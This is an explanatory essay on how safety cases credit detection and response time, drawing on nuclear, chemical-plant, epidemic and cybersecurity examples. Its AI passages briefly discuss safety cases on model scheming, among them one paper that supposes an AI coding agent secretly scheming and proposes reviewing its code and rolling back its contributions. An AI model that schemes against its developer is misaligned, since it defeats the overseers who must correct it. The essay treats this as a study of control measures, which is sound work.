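# Incident response and detection capacity in safety cases for dangerous technologies

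## What a safety case is and how emergency response enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways write safety cases, often because a regulator will not license the system without one. Since about 2024, the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have also adopted the method.

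Much of any safety case concerns prevention. But prevention is seldom complete, and some safety cases also rely on response capacity, the ability to notice a harmful event, decide what to do and stop it in time. Its value depends on the available time, which runs from the start of the event until it is too late to prevent severe harm. The issue is an old one for reactors and chemical plants, and it now comes up for dual-use technologies such as advanced AI and parts of biotechnology, which have valuable uses but can also cause large-scale harm.

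### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim. The argument breaks that claim into sub-claims which, if all true, make the top claim true. Each sub-claim is supported by evidence, such as test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of how the company makes decisions. The scope lists the conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and looks for good reasons to conclude otherwise.

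Buhl and colleagues give a small example about an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free account can use over the internet. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The sub-claims are that the model stays below a set of capability "red lines". The evidence includes an expert consultation that set the red lines, the results of capability tests, and a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The assumptions include a buffer for a year's improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an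 illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough even for near-term systems.

The example still shows why the argument matters as much as the evidence. Nobody can observe a rate of one in ten million per year by testing, and even flawless tests would not show that the technology is safe if the experts drew the red lines in the wrong place.

### From reactors to AI models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce the safety case, in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety regulation had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases spread as an alternative in which the regulator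 sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, although practitioners mostly think it is effective. They also cite critics who say it produces a false sense of assurance.

In 2024, the paper by Buhl and colleagues and *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, brought the method to frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, started a research programme on safety cases in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses an outside review of one of DeepMind's cases, an argument that a model is unable to scheme (to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes).

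Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety engineers at the University of York, think AI researchers lost something when they borrowed the safety case. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. The AI versions, Feakins and colleagues argue, mostly come after development and justify release on the ground that testers could not find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is fit to fly because of choices its engineers made from the beginning, and firing birds into it is one step among many. They also object to how some AI safety cases are constructed, such as a cyber safety case that attaches evidence directly to a claim with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Their sharpest objection is that AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully, but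 that recommendation is worth nothing if researchers adopt the name without the techniques.

This is fair to much of the AI literature, but less so to some of it. Clymer and colleagues tie their framework to a "deployment window". Buhl and colleagues describe a living document that the developer begins during design and updates after release, for instance when someone finds a new jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals). Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage and call it brief.

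The criticism is serious for safety cases that rely on response capacity. A model will stay roughly as it was when its capabilities were tested, but a response team's capacity to cope will change as people leave, the number of users grows, and money is moved elsewhere. An argument that the team will intervene therefore needs fresh evidence for as long as the system runs.

### Three claims about a harm

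A developer can claim that a particular harm cannot begin, that it is unlikely to begin, or that someone will catch it in time. Real safety cases mix these claims, and it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

Nuclear safety combines all of them. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), restated its aims for newer reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). Designers should have "essentially eliminated" accidents in which the containment fails early and releases a large amount of radioactive material, which is a claim, or nearly one, that the harm cannot begin. The claims about likelihood are that severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 100,000 years of a plant's operation, and that a major release should be at least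 ten times rarer. INSAG also wants emergency arrangements for the public, where the claim is that people will act in time.

These have counterparts in AI. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is a claim that the harm cannot begin. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes the harm less likely. Developers can also try to catch the harm in time by watching how people use the model and cutting off those who misuse it.

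Feakins and colleagues give the general order of preference, which is to eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. Catching a harm in time falls under reducing severity. But their AI examples of reducing severity are guardrails and limits on who may use a model, which both act before any harm has started. Even people who complain that AI safety cases neglect what happens after a system's release give little attention to response.

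The claim that someone will catch a harm also needs a different sort of evidence. A developer can show that a model lacks an ability by studying the model, but to show that someone will intervene, the developer has to study people, their authority to act and the speed of the harm. Buhl and colleagues list incident response plans as possible evidence, along with simulation exercises that test them. An exercise is much stronger evidence than a plan, which shows only that somebody wrote down a procedure.

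Their imaginary model has a monitor, an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The system description mentions the monitor, but the safety argument rests entirely on what the model is unable to do. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how soon the staff member reads the flag or what they can do about it. A reviewer would have to ask about both if the developer had based the argument on the monitor, as researchers have since done in a worked case about AI misuse.

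### Nuclear safety: off-site response comes last

In safety arguments for reactors, engineers have long treated response as part of defence in depth, a series of layers in which each takes over when the one before it fails. INSAG set out the standard version, which has five levels, in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation |
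| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Accident management at the plant |
| 5 | Limit radiological harm after a significant release | Off-site emergency response |

INSAG gives prevention priority because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, so measures that keep it in that state are more effective and more predictable than measures that try to rescue it afterwards. Several rules follow for how a safety case may use emergency response. Accident management "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". An operator may not keep running a plant with one element of protection missing just because the others remain.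 It would also be inconsistent to do without off-site emergency plans, even if everyone expects the first four levels to work.

The levels also have to be independent, so that no single failure disables several at once. This is partly because independence makes a very low failure rate easier to support with evidence. If three independent levels each fail one time in a hundred, all three will fail together one time in a million, and engineers can check a rate of one in a hundred against experience. They would have almost no experience to check the rate against if a single level had to reach one in a million by itself.

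Most reactor accidents develop slowly, which is a great advantage to the people responding. Investigations of severe accidents showed that a substantial period usually passes between the first fault and the point at which core damage becomes unavoidable, partly because a reactor's bulk heats up slowly. Plant staff can use that period to work out what has gone wrong and restore cooling. INSAG includes adequate time for operators to respond in its provisions for good design at the first level, and it recommends automatic safety systems for at least the opening phase of an accident, when people are most likely to make mistakes.

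The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels. Small modular reactors now put pressure on this scheme, because some would heat cities and so need sites near where people live. Their designers hope that better safety features will let them relax the siting rules. INSAG's 2024 report partly supports them. A reactor that could release very little may need only modest emergency measures, and in some designs, where the core cannot melt in the usual sense, the fourth level needs a new definition. But INSAG does not extend this reasoning to off-site response, which protects society and does not depend directly on the plant's design. Engineers can be wrong about the earlier levels, and the arrangements have to allow for the unexpected, so designers may scale the fifth level to the hazard but may not "eliminate" it.

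British law also makes emergency planning a separate duty for other major hazards. Offshore oil and gas operators must produce a safety case under one set of regulations and an emergency response plan under another, which dates from 1995. Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require the operator of a high-hazard site to write an emergency plan for the site and the local authority to write one for the surrounding area. So people who do not work for the company and did not write its safety case are responsible for part of the response. The same is true of a reactor, where public authorities carry out off-site measures on the advice of the operator and the regulator.

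### Process plants: what an alarm is worth

Chemical plants and refineries go further and quantify response, using layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). For a single accident scenario, an engineer estimates how often the initial cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Giving a layer credit means counting it towards the level of safety that the safety case claims.

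Suppose a pump fault that could overfill a tank happens once in ten years. An automatic shutdown fails to stop it one time in a hundred, and an operator who hears an alarm fails one time in ten. The tank then overfills about once in 10,000 years, compared with once in 1,000 years without the operator.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. If the shutdown and the alarm rely on the same level gauge, and the shutdown usually fails because that gauge is broken, then the alarm will usually fail too. The true figure is then close to once in 1,000 years. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes a valid layer as independent, specific, auditable and dependable.

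*Control systems*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one in ten as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continuing checks on all of them, one in a hundred may be achievable, but no better. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims the operator's response reduces risk by more than a factor of ten must treat the whole chain, from the sensor through the alarm and the operator to the valve, as a safety instrumented system. Inspectors then look for compliance with the stricter industrial standard for such systems, BS EN 61511.

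One in ten is a poor figure, and even that depends on several conditions. For alarms that matter to safety, the industry guidance that HSE cites calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and the same every time, operators trained in that response, and an alarm they cannot confuse with others. It also calls for the company to state and verify the workload it assumes. An accident bad enough to trigger one alarm may trigger many others, and the operator may then miss the most important one.

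*Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* distinguishes the time available to respond, the time an operator takes to decide and the time the corrective action takes. If deciding and acting together take longer than the time available, the operator's response gets no credit, however well trained the operator is.

An example from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) illustrates both tests. A plant draws liquid from a group of storage spheres, and an operator has to switch to another sphere before the one in use runs low. The accident begins when the operator fails to do so. The ordinary low-level alarm gets no credit, even though the plant inspects it every year as regulations require, because the level indication that the operator failed to act on is part of the cause. Another alarm, driven by the plant's safety instrumented system, leaves more than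 60 minutes to switch spheres. Even with that much time, the analysts list this alarm as a possible layer only if the operator can act quickly enough. The 60-minute figure is specific to this plant and is not a general threshold.

### Credit, or an extra layer

The tank in the earlier example overfills once in 10,000 years with the operator and once in 1,000 without. If the company's limit is once in 10,000 years, the plant can run as it is only if the safety case credits the operator's response. Otherwise, the company has to add another automatic safeguard or keep less of the dangerous liquid on site, and the operator's response reduces the risk further. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would bring the plant to its limit without the operator, and with the operator the tank would overfill only once in 100,000 years. Both plants have the same operator and alarm, but the company that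 credits the response uses its benefit to justify running a greater hazard.

Process companies disagree on whether to credit alarms in their risk calculations or treat them as extra protection outside those calculations. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, which draws on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, reports that some companies give alarms no credit in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), while others credit them with reducing risk by a factor of 100. Nuclear safety treats off-site response as extra protection. INSAG's target for major releases counts the releases that would require a short-term off-site response, so a better evacuation plan does not help a reactor meet the target.

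Both choices have drawbacks. A company that takes credit for response accepts a larger hazard because it expects people to respond well in an emergency, and if it has misjudged them, it has no margin left. But taking credit also means that somebody has to state how well the response will perform and keep testing it. If response is instead an extra layer outside the calculation, it can deteriorate for years without anyone noticing, because no conclusion depends on it. INSAG therefore still asks plants and authorities to exercise their emergency plans periodically.

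## How delay turns into harm

A safety case that relies on response capacity has to show that people will act soon enough. The condition is:

detection time + decision time + time to act < available time

Detection time runs from the start of the harmful event until someone able to act recognises it. Response time covers both deciding and acting, and ends when the harm stops growing.

In 1999, Winn Schwartau proposed that in computer security, protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example, thieves try to rob a jewellery store whose alarm goes off after one second, and the police arrive two minutes later. If the window holds for more than 121 seconds, the police arrive before the thieves get in. If it breaks at once, the thieves have about two minutes inside.

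Fast detection is no use if the response is slow. In February 2014, a pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and reported the hijacking to ground control himself. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort.

### When each clock starts

Available time starts with the event, so detection time has to be measured from the event too. A company that starts measuring when it notices an intruder can report that it stopped the intruder within an hour, even if the intruder had been in its network for a month.

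Some research on AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools) uses the later start. *AIR* (2026), which describes an automatic incident-response system for agents, measures time from when an action triggers one of the system's rules. The paper warns against comparing its figures with dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before discovery. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores how quickly an agent contains a harm "after becoming aware of it". Both measures are sensible for the steps they cover, but neither can show that the whole condition holds. In *AIR*, for example, a harm that triggers no rule is never timed.

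Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), avoids the problem by asking for the intervals separately. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a safety case has to state how long the plant takes to detect a fault and alert the operator, and the last moment at which a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. The operator has to notice the alert, diagnose the fault, plan and act before that moment. For accidents that designers planned for, the safety case should not normally rely on any operator action in the first 30 minutes after the alert, even if analysts expect the operator to be ready sooner. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Like INSAG's advice on automatic systems, the rule guards against operators' early mistakes.

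Western European regulators have a similar 30-minute rule for reactors, but they count the 30 minutes from the initiating event. If the instruments take ten minutes to detect a fault, the European rule guarantees the operator only 20 minutes after the alert, while ONR's still guarantees 30.

The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* counts the delay from a barrier only after the first point at which guards can detect the intruder. Say a fence takes five minutes to cut, a vault door takes ten, and guards need ten minutes to arrive. A sensor that goes off at the first cut in the fence gives the guards 15 minutes, which is enough time to arrive before the intruder gets into the vault. If the only sensor is inside the vault, the intruder is already through both barriers when it goes off, and the guards arrive ten minutes later.

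### Growth during a delay

For threats that spread, the harm from a delay depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of infected people or machines takes to double. If the doubling time is T, a delay of d multiplies the number of cases by 2^(d/T), whatever the starting number.

| Delay | Growth if cases double every 3 days | Growth if cases double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5-fold | 2-fold |
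| 14 days | 25-fold | 4-fold |
| 21 days | 128-fold | 8-fold |
| 28 days | 645-fold | 16-fold |

During a 21-day delay, an outbreak that doubles every three days doubles seven times and grows 128-fold, while one that doubles every seven days doubles three times and grows eightfold. Cutting the delay from three weeks to two makes the faster outbreak about five times smaller and the slower one half as large.

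In *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) found that cases in most of the European countries they studied doubled about every three days or faster before governments intervened. They also found that measures took about nine days to show in the data. After Britain advised people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing for nine days and rose roughly eightfold, which is three doublings. A government that waits to see whether a mild measure has worked before trying a stronger one goes through those three doublings each time.

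The same formula gives the available time. If an outbreak starts with 10 cases and contact tracers can cope with 1,000, they have about 20 days at a three-day doubling time. Doubling the number of tracers adds only three days. Pellis and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where doubling capacity takes immense effort and adds three days.

The response also has to be strong enough to end the growth. Epidemiologists often count in generations of infection, where each infected person infects R others on average. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) states that missing k generations multiplies infections by roughly R^k, and that measures that leave R above one mostly postpone the wave. Under the time condition, such measures do not end the response time, however promptly the government acts.

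### Why a case threshold trips late

Many surveillance systems raise the alarm when reported cases pass a fixed number. By then the outbreak is larger than the reports show, because they lag behind infections and miss some of them. The threshold is therefore not a full safeguard against delay, even though a faster outbreak reaches it sooner.

Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, worked out how late the alarm is. Suppose the health agency learns of a fraction ρ of infections, each after a delay of τ days. In a growing epidemic with doubling time T, the reported count then passes any threshold later than the true count does, by

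τ + T × log₂(1/ρ)

A hypothetical agency acts at 100 reported cases a day but learns of only one infection in four, nine days after it happens. True infections must therefore reach 400 a day to produce 100 reports. If infections double every three days, going from 100 to 400 a day takes six days, and they double three more times during the reporting delay. The agency acts 15 days after true infections passed 100 a day, by which time there are 3,200 a day. If infections double every seven days, it acts after 23 days, but infections have reached only about 975 a day.

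Lowering the threshold for action from 100 cases to 50 gains only one doubling time and does not shorten the lag. *Simulation suggests that rapid activation of social distancing can arrest epidemic development* found that, in a simulated influenza outbreak, a trigger of 15 diagnosed cases instead of 300 allowed action 21 days earlier when R was 1.5 but only six days earlier when R was 3.5, although diagnosed cases grew twentyfold over either interval.

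An agency that knows its reporting delays can correct for some of them. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, estimated that New York City received COVID-19 reports 3.3 days after diagnosis on average, and projected what recent counts would have been without that delay. But the delay is measured from diagnosis, so the correction does not recover the days between infection and the test. In a new outbreak the agency usually does not know ρ or τ either. An agency can also set its trigger by where it expects the outbreak to go next. *Critical timing and extent of public health interventions to control outbreaks*, an Australian modelling study, allowed for about a week between the start of measures and the peak, and looked for triggers that would still keep average reported cases below ten a day.

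Late and missing reports partly cancel out when an epidemic is shrinking, because late reports make it look bigger and missing reports make it look smaller. In simulations with COVID-19 parameters, Parag and colleagues found that the average lag was more than six times as long when the epidemic was growing as when it was shrinking. An agency that has been good at judging when to lift restrictions may therefore still be poor at noticing when to impose them.

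Some of the decision time is deliberate, because false alarms also do harm. Parag and colleagues' rule is to act once the probability that action is needed reaches F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm, M is the loss from failing to act, and correct choices are assumed to carry no loss. A government that thinks a missed epidemic is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act at a probability of 10 percent, while one that thinks they are equally bad should wait for 50 percent.

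Contreras and colleagues argue that measures introduced only after detection are inherently too late, and they want more monitoring of animals, wastewater and the environment. They are right if the aim is to prevent any outbreak. But when an epidemic grows over days or weeks, a faster response still helps, because responding one doubling time sooner halves the number of infections the authorities have to deal with.

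### When growth outpaces people

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft's database software, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was scanning at its full rate, more than 55 million addresses a second. It infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

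Network operators responded quickly, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This reduced the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Responding within half an hour would have saved hardly any machines. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread more slowly, doubling about every 37 minutes. An hour's delay early in its spread meant roughly threefold growth, so a faster response could have made a difference.

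Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. The nuclear regulator ONR similarly expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. But an automatic response can itself be disruptive. Slammer was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues note that if it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much disruption from false alarms is acceptable.

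Another option is to hold an action back until it has passed a check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a developer's claim that it will take down an AI coding agent after confirming that the agent is scheming. The agent's code could reach a product before then, so the paper proposes that no code be used until it has passed review. A slow review then delays the work instead of letting the harm through. Scheming will sometimes be detected only after code has passed review, and staff then have to trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline and remove it until they have checked it again.

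### Hidden preparation and a sudden strike

Some attacks take months to prepare and then do most of their damage at once. Faster emergency response may limit the aftermath, but it cannot prevent that initial damage. Preventing it requires detecting the preparation, so the useful measure of delay starts at the first step an observer could notice.

Nuclear safeguards are inspections meant to reveal whether a state is diverting civil material to weapons. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb. It gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. This is prudent because the state could have done that work unseen.

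These estimates help determine how often inspectors visit. If they checked a store of plutonium metal once a month, a state could remove some the day after a visit and finish the conversion almost three weeks before the next one. The state may also falsify records, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or take small amounts over a long period.

According to an IAEA rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. This standard is weak if the aim is to prevent a bomb. If detection takes the whole conversion time, other governments have only as long to respond as the state needs for transport and assembly, which the IAEA's estimate of conversion time excludes.

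### Where the model fails

The growth formula assumes an unlimited supply of new victims. Applied to Slammer's first ten minutes, it gives about 70 doublings, or more than a billion trillion infected machines. In reality, the worm ran short of uninfected machines and overloaded the networks it was using. The formula is also unreliable when there are very few infections. Contreras and colleagues point out that most infections that jump from animals to people die out, so the formula describes an outbreak only once it is established.

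People also change their behaviour, sometimes before governments tell them to, so a forecast that holds the doubling time constant will overstate the harm from a long delay. When restrictions end, a forecast can instead understate the harm. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimated that new infections in Germany were shrinking by only about 3 percent a day after three rounds of measures. If growth had resumed, the authorities would not have seen it for most of the roughly two weeks between infection and report.

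Several simultaneous releases shorten the time available to respond. Eight equal outbreaks contain as many cases as one outbreak that is three doublings older, or nine days older if cases double every three days. If eight cities each wait for 100 local cases before raising the alarm, the country may have 800 by the time any of them does. Counting cases nationally solves that problem, but the country still needs eight response teams at once.

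The model also does not account for a threat that reacts to the defender. An adversary who knows the threshold can stay below it, or spread first and do the damage later. Moore and colleagues describe a more sophisticated Slammer that would stop scanning once it had infected every vulnerable machine and then lie dormant. They thought that identifying such an attack would probably take hours or days, and that many infected machines might never be found.

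## Detecting and stopping digital attacks

Slammer spread without anyone directing it, but in most serious intrusions today, people break into one computer, move on to others, and then steal data, encrypt files or stay to spy. Defenders can interrupt an intrusion at any step, so how much time they have depends on which harm they want to prevent.

Most published timings come from security companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled, and *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) gives more Unit 42 figures. CrowdStrike (2026) draws on its own monitoring and intelligence. For patching (installing software fixes), SecurityWeek (2026) reported the results of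 Verizon's annual breach study.

| Interval | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to detection (dwell time) | 14 days | Median | Kutscher |
| First access to a second machine (breakout time) | 29 minutes | Average, criminal groups | CrowdStrike |
| First access to a second machine | 27 seconds | Record | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of cases | Sivesind |
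| First access to data theft | Within 4 minutes | Single case | CrowdStrike |
| Release of a patch to first exploitation | −7 days | Estimated mean | Kutscher |
| Full patching of a flaw | 43 days | Median | SecurityWeek |

Mandiant, Unit 42 and CrowdStrike report on their own caseloads. A company that stops an attack by itself rarely calls in outside investigators, so these caseloads probably overrepresent attacks that got far. The three firms also sell faster detection and response. Nearly all the figures describe 2025, before AI began finding software flaws in large numbers.

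### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. That is still far below the 146 days that Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives for 2015, but better detection may not explain the whole fall. Dwell time also ends when attackers send a ransom note, so a shift towards criminals who strike quickly and announce themselves would lower the median even if defenders had not become better at finding intruders.

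Some better evidence of progress is that victims found the first sign of the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 percent the year before. The median time to detection was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to an article on longform.social.

Spies stay much longer, with a median of 122 days, and some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. They hid in routers and in the appliances that staff use to connect from home, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to long stays of this kind. These figures cover only intrusions that were found. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a company that finds a year-old intrusion may be unable to tell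 how the intruder got in or what else they reached.

### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike measured an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal groups, 65 percent faster than in 2024. The typical breakout was probably faster still, because a few slow intruders can greatly raise an average. A well-staffed team might stop an average intruder in time, but only an automatic system could have stopped the fastest one, who broke out in 27 seconds.

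Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then hand their access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant has an even shorter figure for the time between the first access and this hand-off. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. This figure covers only the hand-off, and the second group's attack takes longer. Defenders used to have hours to clean up a minor infection before more dangerous attackers arrived. Because they no longer do, Kutscher advises them to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

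The fastest 25 percent of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, according to the Palo Alto Networks press release reproduced in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. The 72 minutes is often presented as a record, and Palo Alto Networks' own summary attributes it to "the fastest cases", but shorter times have been reported. Unit 42 has cut the time to 25 minutes in some simulated attacks with AI assistance, and CrowdStrike saw theft begin within four minutes in a real attack.

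The 72-minute and 14-day figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases and the second is the median of Mandiant's. Still, the gap is so wide that an intruder who only wants to copy files will usually have finished before anyone notices. Response works better against harms that come later or build up, such as encryption of the whole network or a year of spying.

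More extortionists are stealing data and threatening to publish it without also encrypting it, and data theft is the harm that incident response handles worst. Encryption appeared in 78 percent of Unit 42's extortion cases, down from more than 90 percent in earlier years. Skipping encryption is quicker and removes a signal that used to alert the victim.

Ransomware victims now find it harder to recover because attackers also delete backups and target the systems that manage user accounts and virtual machines. Even after stopping an attack, a victim may have to choose between paying the ransom and rebuilding its systems.

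### From a flaw to a patched machine

Mandiant's estimate of −7 days means that, on average, attackers started using a flaw a week before its patch came out, but they may not have done so with most flaws. If attackers exploit three flaws four days after the patch and a fourth 40 days before it, the mean is −7 days even though three of the four patches came out before the attacks. CrowdStrike's data give a better idea of the proportion, with 42 percent of vulnerabilities exploited before their public disclosure. Customers could not have prevented those early attacks by patching faster.

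For the rest, customers are slow to install patches. In Verizon's latest study, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully dealt with only 26 percent of the flaws in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of those attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of the affected instances were still open, compared with 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of being closed soon. For the instances that organisations did close, the median time was still nine days, but their workload had grown from 69 million instances to 527 million in four years.

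Verizon suggests that these data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching that depends on human triage and approval. The evidence for a fixed limit is weak. Organisations fixed 64 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws, 30 percent more than in 2024, so they can still increase their output, but the total grew faster, by 78 percent. Qualys, which sells automated patching, also has a commercial interest in the idea that people have reached their limit. Still, a safety case cannot assume that patching will keep up with the number of flaws, because in 2025 it did not.

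### Stopping an intruder

Staff usually begin by isolating the infected machines. Monitoring software lets them cut a laptop or server off from the network remotely within seconds. They can't do this with the routers and appliances where spies often hide.

If the intruder logged in with a stolen password, staff have to revoke credentials as well as isolate systems. Identity weaknesses played a part in nearly 90 percent of Unit 42's investigations. Many online services give the user's browser or software a token that keeps it logged in, and a thief who has copied the token may be able to keep using it after the password changes. Staff therefore have to cancel these tokens as well as change passwords.

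Sean Malone, security chief at the software company BeyondTrust, told Sivesind that companies should rehearse and automate a plan for the first 30 minutes, in which they would revoke sessions, replace secret keys, isolate important systems and block outgoing connections. This is sensible, but 30 minutes is longer than the average breakout time, and the plan starts only after someone has recognised the intrusion.

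Patching a vulnerability blocks new intrusions through it but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. The BRICKSTORM malware routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups, so a company that only patches an infected appliance may still have the intruder in its network.

### Seizing a botnet: Emotet

A company can act only on its own systems. Shutting down the servers that criminals use to run attacks requires the hosting company's cooperation or the legal power to seize them. The usual target of these shutdowns is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that the same people control.

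Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a botnet whose operators sold access to other criminals. German federal police opened their investigation in August 2018. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly took control of its servers, and Europol announced the operation on 27 January. Infected computers then contacted servers run by the police. On 25 April, an update distributed by the police removed the malware from those computers. In mid-November 2021, researchers saw new copies of Emotet, which its operators were installing through another botnet.

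The police took about 29 months to reach the servers, and the botnet was back ten months later. The operation prevented many infections in the meantime. But a 29-month response is useless against an attack that does its damage in a day, so a safety case that cites takedowns should present them as a way to reduce crime over years.

### A lucky catch: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it and gradually became one of its maintainers. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a machine remotely.

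Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the affected versions.

The backdoor was detected 34 days after the release and more than two years after Jia Tan's first contributions, but still in time. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Fedora's next stable version was due in April.

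Openness helped Freund find the cause, but nobody had given him the job of looking for backdoors, and he might never have looked if the attacker had written faster code. So the discovery does not prove that open software protects itself because anyone can inspect it, though people sometimes present it that way. In a chemical plant, detection that depended on one engineer's curiosity would not count as a protective layer.

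### What slows the response

In many of its cases, Palo Alto Networks found evidence of the attack in the victim's logs, but during the attack staff had to piece it together from several unconnected systems. Many organisations run 50 or more security products. Operators of chemical plants have the same trouble when one fault sets off dozens of alarms. At the American retailer Target, security software flagged an intruder's malware on 30 November and 2 December 2013. Staff did not act on the alerts, and the company responded only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. By then the thieves had data from about 40 million payment cards.

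Attackers also benefit from nights and weekends. On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. The New York bank was closed on Sunday, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where $81 million had gone. Most of that money left the accounts there on Tuesday, before the banks could stop it.

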